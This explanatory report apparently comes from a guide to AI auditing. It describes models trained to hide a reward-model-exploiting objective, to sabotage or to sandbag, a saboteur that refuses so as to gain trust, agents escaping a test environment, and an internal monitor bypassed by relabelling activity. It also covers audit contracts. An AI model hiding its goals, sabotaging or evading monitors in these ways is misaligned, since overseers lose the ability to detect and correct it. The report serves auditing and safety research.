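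The objective exploited a weakness in how developers train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a chatbot can learn to earn high scores with answers that people don't want. Anthropic's researchers trained this in on purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages:

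1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers, but held a few back. The rebuilt model went on to exploit the held-back biases too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.
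3. They trained it to keep the objective secret under questioning. One of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws, so secrecy also served the objective.

Three of the four teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders (a tool for reading a model's internal values), attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

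This shows that a team limited to queries can miss something that teams with more access find, but it is weak evidence for anything broader. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two mattered more.

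It also doesn't prove that queries could never have worked. In follow-up tests, the researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant, 11.4% did. If samples are independent, 20 of these third-person continuations have a 91% chance of including at least one clue. But the auditor has to think of the trick, have an interface that allows it, and recognise the clue. Both tricks failed almost completely on the version that Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt, after it was trained to be secretive.

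The hidden behaviour in the experiment was also unusually easy to find for anyone with the training data, which included documents describing it in plain language. A developer that rewards the wrong thing by accident won't have written such documents.

### How internal values become leads

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to activity in the brain, because they carry information but are hard to decode. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites an activation a as a sum of a few directions d₁, d₂ and so on, chosen from many thousands, each with a strength f. Training minimises

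‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activation, and the second is a penalty, with weight λ, on the total strength. Suppose the assistant's activation for one CV has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a total strength of 2.8, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a strength of 2. The penalty favours the second option. The auditor then looks at which CVs activate that direction most. If nearly all of them come from people returning to work after a long illness, the auditor has a pattern to investigate.

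An auditor's interpretation of a direction is a guess. Sheshadri and colleagues found a direction in their rebuilt model that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding decimals or recommending a film, and also when it processed the invented documents. But in the original model, before the extra training, the same direction responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers weren't sure that finding it would have helped an audit team.

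A probe is a better tool when the auditor already knows what to look for. The auditor collects the model's activations on texts with and without some property and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. In the simplest version, the auditor subtracts one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction, and the probe measures how far a new activation lies along it. In 2024 Anthropic found that probes could detect when models with backdoors were about to misbehave. But training a probe requires examples, so a probe can't find a fault that nobody has thought of.

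A model may also represent a fact that never affects its output. The assistant could register an illness in a CV and still rate the applicant normally. To check, the auditor can intervene. If d is a direction of length 1, the auditor removes it from the activation and lets the model finish its answer:

a′ = a − (a · d)d

Suppose the ratings of people returning from illness rise by eight points when the auditor removes the suspect direction, but hardly change when the auditor removes a random direction of the same size. That is good evidence that the suspect direction lowers their ratings. The auditor can also add the direction while the model reads other CVs, and check whether the ratings of those CVs fall. Researchers call adding a direction in this way steering.

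Retraining is a slower check. If the auditor suspects a batch of past hiring decisions, they can have the vendor retrain one copy of the model without that batch and another without a random batch of the same size. If the gap closes only in the first copy, the suspect batch probably caused it. This is practical for the vendor's own additional training, but retraining the underlying model would cost far too much.

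Newer tools give auditors leads in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in a sentence or two and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. An accurate rebuild suggests the description kept most of the information. Auditors can read the descriptions without training in interpretability, but they still have to confirm them.

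### What AuditBench found about the tools

Establishing which tools work takes more than one experiment on one model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit it. After the stronger method, the models revealed their behaviour on only about 1% to 2% of test prompts.

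The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
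| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were ways of prompting the model. Tools that read internal values helped on the easier models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents with the weaker secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they did slightly more harm than good. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

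One model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it and gave everyone else normal feedback. The auditing agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then introduced itself the same way and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model. Another model argued against regulating AI. A sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success at detecting this from one run in 16 to eight, though two of the prompting tools reached 15.

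A tool that gives useful evidence on its own may still not help an agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. Honesty steering produced false confessions from models, and the agent wasted time on them. In another case, the autoencoder showed directions related to programming contests, a strong hint that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

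AuditBench is better evidence of what this agent could use than of what the internal values contain. Haiku is a small model, and a specialist might have followed up the hint about programming contests. The researchers also warn that behaviours implanted through brief extra training may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually. Prompting tools may also lose their lead, because models can sometimes notice prefilled answers. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, noticed 9% to 35% of those that went against its preferences.

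A later method, from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), did slightly better. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on that made the copies describe those behaviours when asked. An auditor can attach the add-on to any other model with the same base. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads or changes the model's internal values. But AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is 58%, so the improvement may be tiny.

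The add-on was more impressive on the rebuilt hidden-objective model, where it got the model to disclose 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it. But the model never stated the objective behind them, so an auditor would have learned about some of the biases but not their cause.

False alarms are a serious weakness of the add-on. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose). It reported something like sandbagging in 33% of its answers about those two models, and in 15.8% of its answers about similar models that didn't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single report raises the chance that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. An auditor could ask many times and compare how often the add-on reports sandbagging in different models, but would need models that don't sandbag for comparison.

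### Chain of thought as evidence

An auditor can read a model's chain of thought without special tools, and it sometimes reveals things the model concealed in its answer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one test, an employee pressed one of these models to release another AI system without authorisation. The model refused, which looked like good behaviour, but in its reasoning it mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotage and considered that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to cause damage later.

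An incriminating chain of thought is strong evidence, but an innocent one is much weaker. The text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a model can write plausible reasoning that doesn't. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, a 2026 paper, lists four standard tests:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
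- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. An answer that depends on the reasoning should often change.
- Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the text.

In another common test, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a note that an expert prefers option C. They then count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study of 12 models with public weights, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two studies used different models, so their figures don't show a trend.

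In the 2026 study, a model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Other work cited in the same paper found that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered its faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing its accuracy. A developer could therefore make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence without noticing. An auditor should measure faithfulness on the version under audit rather than rely on a published figure for an earlier one.

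The auditor can also check one piece of reasoning with a test similar to a counterfactual explanation. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive in the reasoning. For the hiring assistant, that factor might be an applicant's lack of a driving licence. If the rating stays the same when the applicant has a licence, the lack of one wasn't the reason for it.

What the model leaves out is harder to check. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, found that models could behave differently when they inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher or worked for certain AI organisations. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, said that this was no longer visible in newer ones, according to Krywko, in *Can independent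 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Auditors ask for the raw reasoning because developers may show outsiders only a summary or the answer, and a summary could leave out the one sentence about a hidden goal. Most of the four tests also require auditors to edit the reasoning and have the model continue from it, which they can't do with only a summary. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that the internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge in models with public weights.

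### Automated auditors and their false alarms

A person can't read thousands of transcripts for every new model, so developers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents. Treutlein and colleagues later tested a similar one on three saboteur models and two benign ones.

| Auditor and task | Hits | False alarms |
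|---|---|---|
| One agent playing the hidden-objective game | 13% of runs | Not measurable, because the game has no innocent model |
| Many agents playing it, with pooled findings | 42% of runs | Not measurable, for the same reason |
| An agent that writes tests for a given behaviour | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it | Included in the 88% |
| An agent that looks for any worrying behaviour | 7 of 10 implanted behaviours | Many transcripts that a person had to sort |
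| An agent alone, looking for saboteurs | 1 of 3 | Neither benign model stood out |
| An agent and a person, looking for saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Single agents did badly at the hidden-objective game partly because they stuck to their first idea, which is why pooling their findings helped. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' successes. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

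In the sabotage exercise, the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts and gave each a summary and scores. The summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage. But two of the three saboteurs did not stand out in the overall report, because the audited models, including the benign ones, often misbehaved in vaguer ways and the averages hid the difference. The human auditor found all three within two hours by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

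These numbers are too small to give reliable error rates. An auditor that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would still clear two out of two about 5% of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. AuditBench has far more runs, but it counts a run as a success if one guess in ten is right, and a company would still need to know which guess to believe. Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic or its research fellows, so an independent group should repeat them before an audit firm relies on the rates.

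### Whether an audit needs interpretability

Looking inside a language model is useful when an auditor has to check a claim that the model has no hidden objective or backdoor. Most audits don't require it. An auditor can compare pass rates for men and women, confirm a version number or check Anna Weber's rejection without examining the model's activations.

The hidden-objective game might suggest that auditors could search the training data instead of looking inside the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives this some support. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician in rare circumstances. Testing the models with fixed sets of prompts revealed nothing until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, but an AI model that screened samples of the training data flagged suspicious examples. Searching the data is also easier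 to explain to a court or a board than finding a direction in a list of numbers.

But some faults are hard to find in the training data. Shenoy and colleagues tested models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a secret code. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a person reading them might have seen nothing wrong. The introspection add-on still identified the loss of refusals at least once for seven of the nine models, though it never mentioned the code. Anthropic also reports that agents with natural language autoencoders can sometimes expose a misaligned model without its training data. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports that they succeed 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for other methods. At that rate, an auditor who relied on them would still usually miss the fault.

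With tools this unreliable, an audit that finds no fault is only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds it 22% of the time, the average on AuditBench's hardest models. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 8%. At AuditBench's best overall rate of 58%, the chance falls to between 4% and 5%. An auditor can reasonably use interpretability to find and confirm faults, but can't yet use it to certify that there are none.

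It makes sense to start with the training data when the auditor can get it, then use the model's internal values to investigate what the data doesn't explain. For the hiring assistant, that means starting with the training data the vendor added. This dataset is probably small enough for a person to read much of it, and the vendor can hand it over without asking the developer of the underlying model.

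## Agreeing the terms of an independent audit

An auditor with good tools still needs permission to use them on the right system and to publish the results. A contract between the auditor and the organization being audited usually settles both. A vendor of hiring software could give a respected outside firm real access and still control the outcome by leaving out the version it retrained for its largest customer, or by cutting a paragraph about how the system treats career gaps before anyone outside reads the report.

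Seven terms do most to decide whether an audit is independent.

| Term | Main choices | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The auditee sets it; the parties agree a list of claims; the auditor can add claims of its own | The audit covers only the systems with the fewest complaints |
| Further access | The auditee decides; the auditee must give reasons for refusing; someone else decides | The report never mentions a refusal |
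| Payment | The auditee pays; donors pay; the people who rely on the audit pay; a common fund pays | The auditor's next contract depends on this result |
| Staff | The auditor chooses; the auditee can object on security grounds; the auditee chooses | The auditee turns down the person who found the last fault |
| Redaction | None; narrow categories, with each cut marked; the auditee approves the whole text | Readers can't tell that anything is missing |
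| Disputes | The auditee's managers settle them; its board does; an outsider does | The manager who refused access also hears the appeal |
| Publication | Nothing; a statement that the audit took place; a summary; a full report | Only the flattering audits appear |

One bad term can make an auditor dependent on the auditee, even if the other terms are sound. For example, an auditor that takes no money from the auditee and chooses its own staff and scope still isn't independent if the auditee has to approve every sentence of the report.

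### From the September pledges to the November agreements

The embedded assessments of 2026 show in unusual detail how these terms work, because several of the parties have described them publicly. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Most earlier outside tests examined a nearly finished model through an interface shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers. It has an interest in the argument because it wants to do embedded work itself, but its point about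 timing is hard to dispute.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the offer included desks, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee-like access".

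Outside experts then tried to specify what the pledges should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Under its conditions, developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. The letter also asked each developer to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree and publish the terms they work under.

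OpenAI published its own principles four days later, naming four areas for assessment. The first was safety cases, structured arguments that a developer is adequately managing the risks of some activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

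On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, but not the pledge.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Terms |
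|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints; relevant training data; monitoring systems; some staff | Four months, six evaluators; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal values, which Goodfire analyses with its own software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of them |
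| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run and takes no payment |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests; many transcripts | Six weeks; no payment; OpenAI may request redactions; no public results about internal-only models |

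Transluce, a non-profit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than a third-party audit. It is mainly for the team whose models Goodfire examines, and it uses Goodfire's own commercial software. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down the offer counts in Goodfire's favour. But an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it, and nobody reading a favourable report could tell whether this had affected the findings. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but customers and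 investors shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

### Scope and the Apollo dispute

OpenAI's announcement listed four claims for Apollo Research to assess, each of which needs different evidence. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same four as questions.

1. **Training did not reward subversion.** An assessor would need the training tasks, the scoring rules and a series of checkpoints from the whole training process.
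2. **Strong tests do not provoke subversion.** This requires the models themselves and enough computing power to attack them.
3. **Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** The evidence is in records of what OpenAI's staff and agents did with the models, and training records can't replace it.
4. **Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** An assessor would have to read the raw chain of thought and test the monitors that read it.

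In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply from OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, who called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, wrote in a memo that the access fell short of OpenAI's own announcement and couldn't support an assessment of the four claims.

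Chen's word "initial" could reconcile the two accounts. If OpenAI plans to start with a small part of the work and add the rest later, Meinke is right about the first step but wrong about the plan. However, OpenAI's announcement promises models, checkpoints and monitoring systems, all in the plural, for the first stage of Apollo's assessment. If Meinke is right about what OpenAI has offered so far, the offer is narrower than that promise and would allow at best a partial answer to the first claim and none to the third.

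The announcement also gave OpenAI wide discretion by promising "selected" models and "relevant" training data without saying who would select them or judge their relevance. An agreement could avoid this by listing the minimum evidence for each claim and treating a claim as unassessed if its evidence doesn't arrive by a set date. The hiring company could write the same terms into its contract with the vendor. For the claim that the model treats men and women alike, the minimum might be a full quarter of scores, with each applicant's sex, and a test account. If the vendor delivered only one month of scores, the report would have to list the claim as unassessed.

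EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said before this dispute that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo signed anyway, which was a reasonable risk as long as it could say publicly that the terms fell short. The agreement lets Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it regards as essential. As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

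### Asking for more access

An audit's scope will change once the auditors see the evidence, so the process for requesting more access matters nearly as much as the original list. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which makes the refusals public but doesn't give Transluce the evidence.

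Charnock and colleagues would go further and give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Evaluators would also get any additional information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. Charnock and colleagues accept that this makes the security burden harder to predict. A developer also can't always explain a refusal without revealing the secret it is protecting. But requiring reasons at least lets someone compare them later. If a vendor cites trade secrets to withhold its training data, its test results and its list of complaints, trade secrets are probably not its real reason.

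Fixed time limits have a similar effect to fixed access. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but spent six because OpenAI agreed to two more visits. Those visits, which depended on OpenAI's goodwill, let the investigators clear up questions and limitations in earlier versions of their report. They still couldn't query the model involved. An agreement could let the assessment continue until the auditor has answered each question to an agreed level of confidence, with a maximum length to control the cost.

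### Staff, interviews and attestation

OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises, and it can screen them on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflict of interest. These grounds are fair, since someone about to join a competitor, for example, shouldn't be reading OpenAI's unreleased tests. But a company can also use "confidentiality" to keep out a critic who publishes a lot. If the auditor had to report how many people the company rejected and on which of the three grounds, misuse would be easier to notice.

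Deciding whom the auditors may talk to is harder. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

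Charnock and colleagues explain that conversations with staff matter because people who build safety systems know things that nobody wrote down, including where the gaps are. The paper also warns that employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is around. An engineer who wants to report that managers ignored a warning probably won't ask those managers to add her to the interview list. Internal messages raise a different problem because they mix safety matters with medical appointments and business strategy. Having a neutral person search them for agreed keywords might be a workable compromise.

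Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can check this and publish it if it has the monitor's logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to an embarrassing fact. OpenAI can decline, and Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

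This rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong or hold a grudge, and a report full of unconfirmed remarks would deserve little trust. But financial auditors and journalists address this by looking for a second source, and they don't need the company's permission to report that two people independently told them the same thing. A better clause would let the auditor publish claims that two or more employees made separately, as long as the report labels them as unconfirmed and prints the company's response next to them.

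### Redaction, publication and disputes

The terms of publication improved between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from its contracts with outside testers at the time. Testers had to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were confidential, so testers couldn't describe their conditions without permission. The 2026 assessors can describe theirs in public, and Transluce has editorial control over its report.

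One of the two restrictions remaining in Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI see the report in advance and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. Transluce can say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers may not be able to see the evidence for those conclusions.

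The other clause prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Suppose it found that a released model deceived users in 1% of tests and an internal model did so in 12%. The public report would include only the 1% figure. Yet the internal model may already be writing OpenAI's code, and risks from internal use are the main reason for embedding auditors. The clause therefore keeps out of the public report the results that outsiders would find hardest to get elsewhere.

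OpenAI has a plausible reason not to publish results about unreleased models, since competitors would learn from them what OpenAI has. But a percentage range, or a statement that the released model is not representative of the internal ones, would reveal much less. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is a safeguard if the committee acts on them, but customers, investors and legislators would still have to trust the committee's judgement.

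Charnock and colleagues propose a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would mark any redaction that affects a conclusion. A bare statement that a review took place is near the other end of their scale, one step above publishing nothing. A company could quote that statement in its advertising even if the review had gone badly.

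It is reasonable to give a vendor time to fix a problem before publication if the report would show attackers how to exploit it, but a delay with no end date is a bad term. The hiring vendor might need 60 days to repair a fault that lets hidden text raise an applicant's score. It has no such reason to delay telling customers that the model gives lower scores to people with career gaps, because nobody can exploit that knowledge and applicants miss out on jobs while the vendor works on the repair.

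When the parties disagree about a redaction or a refusal, Transluce can appeal to its contact at OpenAI, then to the executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which it can also approach directly. The committee is independent of management, so appealing to it is much better than appealing to the manager who refused, but it is still part of OpenAI's own structure. No outsider can order OpenAI to hand anything over, which helps to explain why Apollo's complaint ended up on social media. Chen objected to that pressure, but OpenAI should expect assessors to use publicity if it is their only remedy. A neutral arbitrator with a two-week deadline would suit both sides better.

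### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic hosted the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw the employee found. The monitor covered only activity that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool, so an agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to give its activity another label. METR noted that some of the flaws would have been very hard to see without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which is good evidence that embedding reveals things remote testing wouldn't.

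The pilot's terms were weaker than its results, because it was a single engagement with a small scope and only a tentative plan to repeat it. Under an arrangement like this, a developer can invite evaluators when it expects to do well and put them off when it doesn't. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and its first result was uncomfortable. But until evaluations happen on a schedule, readers can't tell whether a company is confident in its systems or only inviting evaluators when it expects to do well.

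Amodei's pledge of ongoing access would solve that problem, and it offers more access than OpenAI's November agreements. But giving evaluators a laptop and an employee's permissions doesn't settle who can redact, who hears disputes, or whether results about internal models may be published. Employees normally can't publish anything without approval, so an evaluator with exactly an employee's rights would be free to say very little about what they saw. A chief executive's promise is no more binding at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and Anthropic should face the same questions on each of these points.

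METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why the terms of an audit matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

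Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding each example, but together the omissions made its monitoring look better, and people who saw only the public version could not have noticed. Two terms limited the damage. Anthropic let METR see the withheld material, and METR could publish the direction in which it changed METR's mind. The second term requires a developer to give up almost no secrecy, so every agreement that permits redaction should let the auditor state whether the missing evidence makes the company look better, worse or about the same.

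### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

An auditor can also lack independence for reasons that access clauses would not reveal, such as a job offer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025 to try to standardise the checks. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and a checklist. Evaluators use it to document the conditions they worked under, so that readers can compare evaluations. Transluce plans to do this in its report on OpenAI.

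A checklist like this is useful mainly because it makes omissions visible. If every evaluator has to record who paid and who could edit the text, readers can see when an answer is missing, though the checklist can't ensure that the answers are good.

In the most detailed criticism of AEF-1, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company under evaluation, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's part-ownership but does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them, that it is lenient about family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and sets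 up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

Most of these gaps look easy to close. The checklist could ask about jobs and consulting in the past three years, any offer during the evaluation, and the investments of large donors. Charnock and colleagues note that registered US financial audit firms already have to describe in writing, before accepting a client and every year afterwards, all relationships that might reasonably affect their independence. Auditors, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors also face cooling-off periods before joining an organisation they have examined. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

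Banning auditors with any past connection to a developer would go too far. Few people know how to test these models, and many of them have worked for a developer. Excluding them all would leave audits to people who are independent but lack the expertise to recognise faults.

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and disclosing that doesn't remove it. The same problem affects AEF-1, because Transluce, which depends on access to developers, founded and chairs the forum that defines acceptable access. This doesn't show that the standard is too lenient, and the forum's September letter asked developers for more than OpenAI has given. But customers and affected people should have a say in the next version, because they don't depend on developers for future access.

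### Terms set by law

A law can fix some of these terms so that an auditor doesn't have to negotiate them. Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. Under its SB 315, large developers of the most capable models must hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the section of the law that governs them. That section also requires each developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

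This takes away the developer's choice of whether and when to have an audit, but the developer still hires the auditor. An audit of compliance can also be narrower than an audit of safety, because a developer could publish a framework with modest promises, keep them all, and pass. Someone relying on an Illinois audit should read the framework before the auditor's conclusion.

The EU has specified more about who the auditor should be than about what the contract should contain. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", and the EU is still working out what that involves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on qualifications and independence. Through the Commission's *Call for participants*, its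 AI Office has since asked experts for input on embedded evaluations.

Two California bills addressed who approves auditors. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813's approach gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405's register would do little to improve individual audits, but it would give customers somewhere to complain about bad audits.

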